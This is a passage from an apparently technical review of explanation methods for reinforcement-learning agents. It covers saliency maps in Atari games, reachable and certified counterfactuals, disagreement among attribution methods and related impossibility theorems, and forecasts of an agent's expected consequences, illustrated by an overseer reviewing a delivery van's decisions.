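In Breakout, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball score repeatedly from behind. The agent's saliency map was bright around such a tunnel, which fits the popular view that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the bright area should move with the tunnel, so Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

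This is good evidence that the agent had no general concept of a tunnel. It is weaker evidence that the agent didn't aim at the tunnels it normally made, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. An agent that always digs on the right may never have seen a tunnel on the left, so the edited frame could be possible in the game but unreachable under the policy.

#### The score in Amidar

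Amidar is a maze game in which the player has to cover every path and avoid enemies. The number showing the score was often as salient as the player. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways and played 50 games of up to 1,000 steps with each. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency:

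| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every few steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not reported |
| Random number every few steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The agent did worse under all four changes, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The maps therefore couldn't show which changes would do the most damage. According to the main text, only one of the correlations for object maps is significant, but according to the appendix, all of them are except the one for the fixed score. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since even a correlation of 0.286 explains only 8% of the variance.

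The maps correctly indicated that the displayed score affected the agent's output, and interfering with the score did harm the agent's performance. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the score, and the experiment doesn't settle that either. A score that counts down from 3,000 can't occur in real play, even though each frame looks normal, so the agent may have failed only because it had never encountered such a sequence.

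#### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. This predicts a negative correlation between distance and saliency. Atrey and colleagues measured it over 1,000 frames of normal play and then again after moving the enemies closer or further away:

| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, normal play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
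|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(For the second enemy's object maps in normal play, the paper prints −0.298, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits −0.030.)

Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that distance and saliency are unrelated is too strong for the perturbation maps. In normal play, the two had a weak negative correlation for all five enemies, so nearby enemies did tend to be brighter. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation almost disappeared for three of them and changed sign for the second enemy. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are near may therefore have caused the brightness. But the tests with moved enemies used small samples, apparently little more than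 a hundred frames for most enemies, so they could have missed a weak effect.

#### Other agents and later work

These experiments used one training algorithm, one network design without memory, and two games with no randomness, so they don't establish how often saliency maps mislead people about other agents. They show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong, and that watching more maps wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those by experiment. Agents with memory would be harder to test this way, because earlier edits could affect their memory.

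Later researchers have tested agents' saliency maps in other ways. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) checks whether the maps depend on what the network has learned and whether the pixels they rank highest influence the decision. These are useful tests of the maps themselves, but they don't repeat the Breakout or Amidar experiments or test people's interpretations of the maps. Practice seems to have changed little, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes a typical study as making maps of one agent in a few states and interpreting them by eye.

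### Asking for a state the agent could reach

Some methods explain an agent's action by showing people a counterfactual state in which the agent would have acted differently. Suppose a van stops for fuel only when its tank is less than a tenth full. If it reaches the last filling station with a third of a tank, the most similar state in which it would stop is the same state with the tank just under a tenth full. The van can't reach that state, because by the time its tank is that low, the station will be far behind.

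The explanation is still informative. An overseer who knows the road can see that a threshold of a tenth is much too low. But someone who took it as a forecast might let the van continue in the belief that it would refuel when it needed to. Reachability therefore matters most when people use a counterfactual state as a forecast or as advice. (An overseer could also avoid the problem by comparing alternative actions in the present state instead of looking for alternative states.)

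In their 2022 review, Gajcin and Dusparic criticize existing methods for measuring similarity by features alone, because two states with similar features may be many steps apart. They propose that a good counterfactual for an agent should also be close in time and reachable through actions available in the environment. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, an explanation of why the agent didn't attack might be that it would first have to build an army.

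Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, turned this into a method. RACCER starts from the present state and builds a tree of possible action sequences, looking for a state in which the agent would choose the requested action. It compares the candidates on three measures:

1. Reachability is the number of actions needed to get there.
2. Fidelity is based on how likely the agent itself would be to take those actions.
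3. Stochastic certainty is based on how often the agent really does choose the requested action after the sequence, over repeated simulations in which chance events can vary.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a generative network to turn one state into a similar one where the agent would act differently. In the first task, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls that can block its way and grow back. In the second, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with slippery squares. Values in the last three rows range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

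| Measure | Dragon: RACCER | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a state | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% | 100% |
| State was realistic | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent chose the requested action there | 100% | 58% | 100% | 46% |
| Reachability | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Fidelity | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty of the result | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

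Much of RACCER's advantage is built into the method. It discards any state in which the agent wouldn't choose the requested action, it can generate only states that the environment allows, and it searches for low scores on the last three measures. GANterfactual-RL also got the worst possible score on those measures whenever its state didn't appear in a search tree of limited depth. More tellingly, the agent didn't choose the requested action in around half of GANterfactual-RL's states, although Gajcin and Dusparic suggest this may be because the method's design suits images better than small grids.

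RACCER's fidelity scores are also poor. Judging by them, the agent would follow the whole action sequence to a counterfactual state only about 21% of the time in the dragon task and 40% in Frozen Lake. The agent can reach these states under the rules, but it often would not do so by itself.

RACCER found no state in 123 of the 500 dragon cases. In 80 of these, no such state existed because a well-trained agent would never choose the requested action. In the other 43, or 8.6% of all 500, RACCER missed a possible answer. In Frozen Lake it missed only 5 of 400, or 1.25% (the paper prints 0.0125%). An overseer would benefit from knowing which kind of failure occurred, since learning that an agent never stops in a given situation is a useful warning, while learning that the search found nothing reveals little about the agent.

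Gajcin and Dusparic also tested the explanations on people, using the dragon task. After seeing examples with explanations, 121 participants predicted the agent's actions in new states. Those who had seen RACCER's explanations were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for those who had seen the other method's, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants also had to choose between two agents, one that avoided costs and one that saved time. The RACCER group picked the right agent 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, which was not a significant difference. No group went without explanations, so the study can't show whether either method was better than just watching the agent.

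### Certifying that a counterfactual is feasible

Impossible states are especially common when a method changes numbers that have to fit together, such as a delivery company's orders and opening hours. In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi (2026) studied neural policies that plan delivery routes, choose which customers to visit on a limited travel budget, and schedule jobs on machines. When Afifi altered the problems at random without any checks, only 19.3% of the results passed a basic arithmetic test. The rest had faults such as negative customer demand or a delivery window that closed before it opened.

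His method looks for a small change that makes the policy choose a different action, and checks that change in two stages. A quick test first rejects impossible numbers. A constraint solver, which searches for a solution that satisfies all the rules, then checks that the altered problem can still be solved. If it can, the method certifies the counterfactual. If the solver runs out of time, the method rejects the change, so it may discard some valid ones.

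| Task | Decisions examined | Changes found that alter the action | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | 384 | 344 | 344 |
| Customers on a travel budget | 384 | 315 | 281 |
| Job scheduling | 384 | 59 | 59 |

The solver rejected nothing in two of the three tasks, so the arithmetic test did most of the filtering. In job scheduling, the search found a change for only 15% of decisions. The policy's choices there may be stable, or 128 random attempts per decision may have been too few.

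Afifi also used the certified changes to judge attribution scores. For each decision, he treated the constraint type that changed most as the correct answer and checked how often an attribution method ranked that type first. A plain gradient method did so for 75.0% of the route decisions and 35.2% of the travel-budget decisions. Weighting the gradients by how strongly each constraint limits the best solution raised these figures to 96.5% and 77.2%. However, for each task, the same constraint type was the most common correct answer under every setting he tried, so a method that always named that type might also have scored well.

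The certificate guarantees that the altered problem has a solution, but not that a dispatcher could create that problem or that the policy would face the same decision in it. If a customer's delivery window had been an hour later from the start, the policy might have sent the vehicle somewhere else at the first stop, and the decision being explained would never have come up.

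## Why attribution methods disagree about the same decision

If the van's overseer ran two attribution tools on the proposal to drive on, one might rank the fuel level first and the other last. The tools may be computing different quantities, in which case both rankings can be correct. A single tool can also give conflicting rankings, either because it uses random samples or because someone has retrained the policy and the new version drives just as well in a different way. Researchers call both problems disagreement, although their causes and remedies differ.

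### Different quantities, different answers

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of these methods, gives an example of two correct but conflicting scores. A model has one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ the curve is almost flat, so the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a line from a baseline input to the actual one, and with a baseline of 0 it gives a score of 0.993. The scores differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at $x = 1$, while integrated gradients measures the total change in the output as the input moves from 0 to 1.

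The taxonomy traces such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from the baseline, which altered inputs to try, and how to divide a quantity among neurons when passing it back through a network. Its main principle is that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four. It recommends checking in this order:

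1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and what they mean by an absent feature.
3. Estimate how much of the difference is approximation error by rerunning each method with more computation.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks find no explanation.

The gap between the two scores, 0.034 and 0.993, shows that the model's output has levelled off by $x = 1$. The scores would have been equal if the output were a straight line through zero. Someone who knows how both scores are defined can infer this from the gap, but an overseer who sees two unlabelled rankings can't.

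The first check is harder for policies because they have several outputs to explain. Even for behaviour alone, an engineer can choose between an action's probability and its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Suppose a snow warning raises the logit for driving on from 0 to 1 and the logit for stopping from 0 to 3. The warning's score is +1 for the "drive on" logit but −0.38 for the probability of driving on, which falls from 0.5 to 0.12.

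Q-values cause a similar problem. Suppose there is a toll just past the filling station that costs the van 50 points whether or not it refuels. Compared with a full tank and a free road, the scores are:

| Output explained | Low fuel | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of driving on | −37.7 | −50 |
| Q-value of driving on minus Q-value of stopping | −37.7 | 0 |

The toll is the most important feature in the first row and irrelevant in the second. An overseer choosing between the two actions needs the second row, but running SHAP on the proposed action's Q-value produces the first.

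Random sampling can make scores differ even when every choice is the same. In the parliament example, a tool that samples ten joining orders can't give each of the three parties its exact score of 1/3, because ten isn't divisible by three. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.15, which falls to 0.015 with 1,000 orders. Running the tool twice will usually expose the problem, and more samples will fix it.

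### How much methods disagree

The best-known measurements come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods conflict over the same prediction. Nearly all thought that score sizes could not be compared across methods. The data scientists cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

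The team turned these concerns into six measures and used them to compare six methods on four datasets. Disagreement varied widely. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.

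One of the more reassuring results is little evidence that the methods agree. For a model that predicted reoffending from seven features, the methods' top-five lists overlapped fairly well. But any two lists of five features chosen from seven share at least three, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average.

The pattern of agreement on this dataset fits the taxonomy. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, consistently agreed. Integrated gradients also agreed with input-times-gradient, which multiplies each slope by the input's value. Methods that measure slopes disagreed strongly with methods that take the input's value into account.

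Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people who work with attribution methods (24, according to the paper's introduction). In 86% of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. When they rejected one explanation in favour of another, they chose SHAP in about two-thirds of cases.

### Disagreement about agents

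The main comparisons on agents predate 2025 and mostly involve games. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. It used an insertion score, which starts with a fully masked screen, uncovers the pixels in the order the map ranks them, and records how quickly the agent's original output returns. The test used two kinds of mask and two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage. These are the average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

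| Output and mask | Black patches | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black mask | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black mask | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random mask | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random mask | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

(RISE averages over many random masks, and SARFA counts only changes specific to the chosen action. The table omits LIME, which never came first in this game.)

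No method was best throughout, even though the researchers had tuned the methods' settings to do well on this kind of test. The results also varied widely between states. SARFA did best on the advantage with a black mask. None of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected highlighted the game's score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. Like the toll, the score helps to predict the return but is little help in choosing a move.

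The maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed surprisingly little when the researchers randomised the network's output layer, which directly determines the action. This is probably because the method adds up changes in the scores of all actions. Counting only the change in the chosen action's score made the maps depend much more on that layer.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven methods on agents whose inputs are lists of numbers. One test sets the most important features to zero and checks how often the agent still chooses the same action. Another adds a little noise to those features and measures the change in the network's output. On the lunar lander task, the winner of each test came fifth in the other:

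| Method | Same action after zeroing (lower is better) | Output change after noise (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 5.258 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 5.988 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 5.963 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 5.930 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 6.179 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 4.847 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 4.953 |

The team developed TabularSHAP and attributes its mediocre result in the noise test to the weaknesses of such tests. The zeroing test also has a weakness, because zeros are hardly neutral in this task. They describe a lander that is upright, motionless and centred on the landing pad. TabularSHAP also explains decision trees trained to imitate the agent's actions, and these trees may not respond to small changes as the agent's network does.

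A factory study shows that it is hard to choose an attribution method by whether its results make sense. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) applied DeepSHAP and input-times-gradient to an agent that decides which product to make next. They expected the agent to avoid running out of stock and switching products unnecessarily. Both methods' results matched these expectations for two of the four products. For the other two, input-times-gradient gave low scores and only partly supported the expectations, and in a second week of production it gave contrary results. The researchers judged DeepSHAP more suitable.

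This disagreement comes partly from the formulas. Input-times-gradient always gives zero to a feature whose value is zero, so it can't credit the fact that a product was *not* the last one made. DeepSHAP compares each input with a background average and can credit that fact, which turned out to be its main evidence about switching for those two products. The expectations were also hard to refute. A full stock of a product should discourage making more of it, but Fischer and colleagues allow that the agent may continue anyway to avoid a switch, so agreement with such expectations is weak evidence that a method describes the network correctly.

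### A score that can't answer the question

Two impossibility theorems help to explain why better software won't remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about a model's behaviour near the present input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete, which is the efficiency axiom under another name: its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline distribution.
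2. The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline distribution includes values further away.
4. The possible models are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question near the present value with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere.

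Under these premises, no rule that answers the question from the scores alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. A rule's sensitivity is how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. In the worst case over models, the two add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

A van whose policy depends only on fuel shows why. Each row of the table is a possible policy, with its probability of driving on at three fuel levels:

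| Slightly less than a third of a tank | A third of a tank | Slightly more | Average over the baseline | Score for fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Completeness requires the score to be 0.9 minus the average. The first three policies respond to a small loss of fuel in three different ways, but they all get +0.3. The first and last policies respond identically near the current fuel level, but their scores differ because they behave differently at levels further away. Linearity extends the argument to a van with more inputs. If its policy depends only on fuel, fuel must get the same score as it would if it were the only input.

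These premises fit many policies. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement are both complete and linear. Fuel and speed vary continuously, and a background sample of recorded states normally includes distant values. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet the fourth premise if the output is a logit or a Q-value. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some of the models in the general proof, but all four policies in the table stay within that range.

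When features are correlated, conditional replacement isn't linear in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But conditional scores couldn't distinguish the four road-sign networks either.

The theorem leaves open whether scores are useful for the policies that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution scores on ten networks for each of eight datasets, using the scores to predict how the output would respond when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no method did well on images. The networks were classifiers and predictors, so the results don't give an error rate for policies.

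The theorem also doesn't imply that methods must disagree, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* interprets it that way. Two complete and linear methods could agree perfectly and still be useless for answering the question.

### A ranking that changes with retraining

The other theorem concerns retrained models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

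1. It is faithful, so it matches the order of importance in the model it describes.
2. It is stable, so it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
3. It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the same word for scores that add up to the right total.)

The proof also assumes the Rashomon property, which means that training can produce similarly good models that rank the correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose one version of the van's policy relies mostly on fuel and another mostly on distance driven since refuelling. A faithful ranking puts fuel first for one version and distance first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Declaring a tie would avoid the contradiction, but a complete ranking can't contain ties.

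Retraining a model reverses the importance ranking of two interchangeable features half the time. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose training many models and averaging the SHAP scores, accepting ties where features are interchangeable. The number of models needed is about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies between models. A gap one fifth the size of $\sigma$ requires about 68 models, and no number of models is enough if there is no gap.

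Correlated features are common in policies, and different training runs can easily produce different policies. But the theorem is about a feature's overall importance in a model and is stated for supervised learning, so the 68% doesn't carry over to policies or to single decisions. Stability across retraining also matters less to an overseer who is watching one policy. In the road-sign example, one network follows the arrow and the other uses the distance. Averaging their marginal scores gives 0.25 for each feature, which is wrong for both networks.

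Stability matters after an update. If an overseer has learned from months of SHAP plots that the van responds mainly to fuel, retraining the policy can make that knowledge obsolete without visibly changing the van's ordinary driving.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

Averaging several methods helps only when they estimate the same quantity with random error. Averaging the slope at $x = 1$ (0.034) and the total change from 0 (0.993) gives 0.51, which is neither quantity. Averaging also doesn't avoid the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because if two methods are complete and linear for the same baseline, so is their average.

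Another approach is to train the model until the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. This could make a model easier to explain, but agreement alone doesn't make the explanations correct. For an agent, this training would also add an objective that might compete with maximising return.

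Choosing the method with the best deletion score favors occlusion methods. Deletion tests replace features and measure the change in output, which is almost exactly how occlusion methods compute their scores. If both use the same replacement, no method can beat occlusion on the first deletion, because occlusion's top-ranked feature is the one whose replacement changes the output most.

For example, an occlusion method that sets the van's fuel reading to zero gives fuel a high score, because the policy responds as if the tank were empty and stops. A deletion test that also sets the reading to zero makes the same mistake of treating an unknown fuel level as an empty tank, so the method scores very well on it. The loan test by Chen and colleagues favoured marginal scores for a similar reason.

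The Atari researchers rejected deletion scores because they are so similar to the methods under test, but their insertion scores had the same weakness. Changing the occlusion patches from black to grey raised the method's Q-value score in Pac-Man from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used a random mask. When the test used a black mask, the same change lowered the score to roughly the level of a random map. The agent and the game stayed the same, so the score depended largely on whether the method and the test hid pixels in a similar way.

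Retraining a model without its highest-ranked features avoids testing it on kinds of inputs it never saw in training. But retraining an agent produces a new policy, so the test measures that policy instead of the original. Most of the retrained Hopper robots managed without a sensor that the original depended on.

### Fix the question and query the policy

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which you decide exactly what you want to know and then run the model on enough inputs to find out. For example, an overseer might ask whether any fuel level below a third of a tank would make the van much less likely to drive on. Software can keep the other readings fixed, try a range of fuel levels and report the probability of driving on at each one. This would distinguish the first three policies in the fuel table.

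Their analysis also gives the number of queries needed, if there is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$. It can't jump, so it must differ from its original value over a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, unless the largest change is at the edge of the range. The chance that at least one of $n$ random queries lands in that stretch is

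$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the probability of driving on can change by at most 0.1 per hundredth of a tank, then $L = 10$. Each query has a 30% chance of detecting a change of 0.5 somewhere in the bottom third of the tank, and ten queries have a 97% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries to check ten features for a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity. That is feasible for a small policy network but takes a lot of compute for an agent built on a large language model.

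Attribution can still help developers decide what to investigate. Xiong and colleagues wanted to know why a bot in an online fighting game attacked twice before using a special skill, when expert players attack only once. SHAP values for the second attack pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The developers investigated and found the cause, a bug that stopped the game from detecting that the bot was on the ground. After they fixed it, the bots learned the expert sequence.

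Direct queries also have limits. Changing only the fuel reading may create a state that can't occur, and the result shows only what the policy would do. To find out whether the van will run out of fuel, the overseer can simulate the trip once after driving on and once after stopping.

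## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

The overseer can compare what happens in two simulated trips without scoring any features. Several methods likewise explain an action by its likely consequences. But they make different kinds of forecasts, which are useful for different questions and easy to confuse.

Suppose a second filling station on the empty stretch, twelve steps away, was open during the van's training but has since closed.

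| Question | How to find out | Answer for the van |
|---|---|---|
| What will probably happen if it drives on? | Run the policy forward in an up-to-date simulator | The tank runs dry on step twenty |
| What did training lead it to expect? | Keep a record of expected future states during training | It refuels at the second station on step twelve |
| What would happen if it stopped here? | Run the simulator again with a different first action | It loses 3 points and arrives |

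The overseer needs the two simulated trips to decide whether to veto the action. The expectation from training explains why the van's proposed action is to drive on. With a discount factor of 0.95, a stop on step twelve subtracts only $0.95^{11} \times 3$, or about 1.7 points, from the discounted return, while stopping now subtracts 3. An engineer needs to know this to fix the van, but an overseer who took it as a forecast would let the van drive on.

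### What training led the agent to expect

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, devised a way to keep such a record. As the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a "belief map" $H(s,a)$ for each state and action. The map covers every pair of a state and an action, and gives the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit that pair after taking action $a$ in state $s$. ("Belief" is only a name for these learned numbers.)

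In Q-learning, each step moves the Q-value slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The belief map gets a matching update:

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a map with a one at the current state-action pair and zeros everywhere else. The expected future is therefore the current pair plus the discounted expected future from the next state.

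If the reward depends only on the state and action, and both tables start at zero, multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding up the results always gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

This holds throughout training because multiplying the update for $H$ by the rewards gives exactly the update for $Q$. Multiplying each entry in the map by its reward shows how much that outcome contributes to the Q-value. For the van's "drive on", the entry for refuelling at the second station is 0.57, which multiplied by −3 gives −1.7. If the van had trained on the road as it is now, the map would instead have an entry of 0.38 for running dry, which multiplied by −100 gives −37.7.

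Yau and colleagues compared two blackjack agents, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of stored experience. They gave the game separate end states for going bust, winning, tying and losing, so the map also shows how often the agent expects each result. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the poorly trained agent's map for taking a card put too much weight on going bust, and that agent stopped taking cards too early. A hand of 7 can't go bust on the next card, so the excess weight must come from later cards. Playing hands forward would show that the agent stops early, but not that an exaggerated risk of going bust was the reason.

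A belief map can differ from a simulation even when the agent has learned nothing false. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, rerunning an episode from the same start always gave the same result, but the map was spread over many states. The agent receives positions and speeds only in coarse bins, so different starts that fall in the same bins look identical to it and can lead to different futures.

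Belief maps are practical only for small problems. A simulated taxi task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 state-action pairs. Each pair has its own map with an entry for every pair, so a full set contains nine million numbers. Yau and colleagues also trained networks to approximate the maps, but the guarantee then fails because networks start with random weights. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to make unnecessary or harmful corrections to the agent.

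### What a value function can't reveal

The same paper proves that nobody can recover an agent's intentions afterwards from an ordinary value function if the task has more than one optimal policy. The proof uses a small example in which an agent starts at $s_0$ and can move up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$. From $s_1$, moving up again earns 2 and moving down earns 1. From $s_2$, moving down again earns 2 and moving up earns 1. The best return is 2 either way, so we can't tell from a value of 2 at the start whether the agent will go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the taxi task, where the best and second-best actions led to different routes of equal value.

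They conclude that no method applied after training can produce this kind of explanation. That goes well beyond the proof, which concerns only values. Someone who also has the policy and knows where each move leads can simulate what the agent will do next. If the agent proposes to go up at $s_0$, it will arrive at $s_1$, where up is worth 2 and down is worth 1, so it will go up again. An overseer already knows the proposed action, which settles the tie at $s_0$.

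If training has converged and its environment is still available, that person can even calculate the belief map afterwards by adding up discounted visits over many runs. But once the training data and environment are gone, it may be impossible to recover the expectations from the values. The van's Q-value of −1.7 for driving on fits a stop at the second station, but it also fits a 1.7% chance of running dry on the next step. A simulator of today's road can't be used to determine which the van learned. The theorem is therefore a good reason to record expectations during training, but it doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting what the agent will do.

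### Causal chains from an action to its goal

A full list of future states can be hard to read. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reduces it to a chain of causes connecting the action to a reward. Its "action influence model" is a graph in which each arrow means that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. People draw the graph by hand, and regression on the agent's experience estimates the size of each effect. To explain an action, the software follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the variables that earn reward. If the chain is long, the software shows only the first and last links.

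In one example, an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II builds a supply depot, and a person asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model's optimal number is three. The answer is that having more depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the models were accurate enough to be useful by using them to predict agents' next actions in six tasks. With linear regression, accuracy ranged from 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot to 94.7% for StarCraft. The explanations also helped people predict the StarCraft agent's actions in a study with 120 participants.

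However, the prediction rule does not use the policy. It selects the action linked to the largest predicted change in a variable, on the assumption that the agent acts almost optimally. The chain therefore describes what an action is good for, whether or not that is why the policy chose it. "Drive on to save time, because the goal is to deliver punctually" would sound like a sensible explanation of the van's mistake, but the chain would include the empty tank only if the person who drew the graph had thought of it.

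*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph from data instead. Its method uses statistical tests on recorded experience to determine which variables affect which, then simulates several steps of the policy and traces the paths from the action to the rewards. In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, the method identified the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a version without the statistical tests.

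The learned graph can still lack important links. In a StarCraft task about producing soldiers, it had no link from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers bring in more money. According to Yu and colleagues, the link was missing because the agent hadn't sufficiently explored the effects of building more workers. If the van had never run out of fuel in training, its graph could similarly lack a link between fuel and breakdowns, and the explanation for driving on would leave out the risk of a breakdown.

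### Showing risk beside reward

A single Q-value combines progress and danger, so a large expected reward can hide a serious risk. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, train two separate networks, one to estimate future task reward and one to estimate the future cost of safety violations:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, c_{t+k}\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a violation, such as hitting a wall, and $T$ is the last step. The method groups similar states and draws a graph whose arrows show the agent's actions and their probabilities. It labels each group with its average task and risk estimates.

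Discounting also shrinks the estimate of a delayed danger. If running dry has a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.8, the risk of driving on is 0.014. An overseer might read this as a 1.4% chance of a breakdown, even though the breakdown is certain.

Shefin and colleagues tested how closely the graphs matched five agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. During an attack, an adversary forced some harmful actions. Three of the agents had different safety methods to protect them:

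| Agent | Actions matching the graph | Error in risk | Error in task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Unprotected, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Protected by AdvExRL | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Protected by RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Protected by SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The paper's introduction puts the error in risk below 33.5%, but this is true for only one of the five agents. For the protected agents, the graph predicted the wrong action about two-thirds of the time. The paper measures these errors against values from the agent's policy, apparently not against actual collisions, so they don't show how well the display predicts harm.

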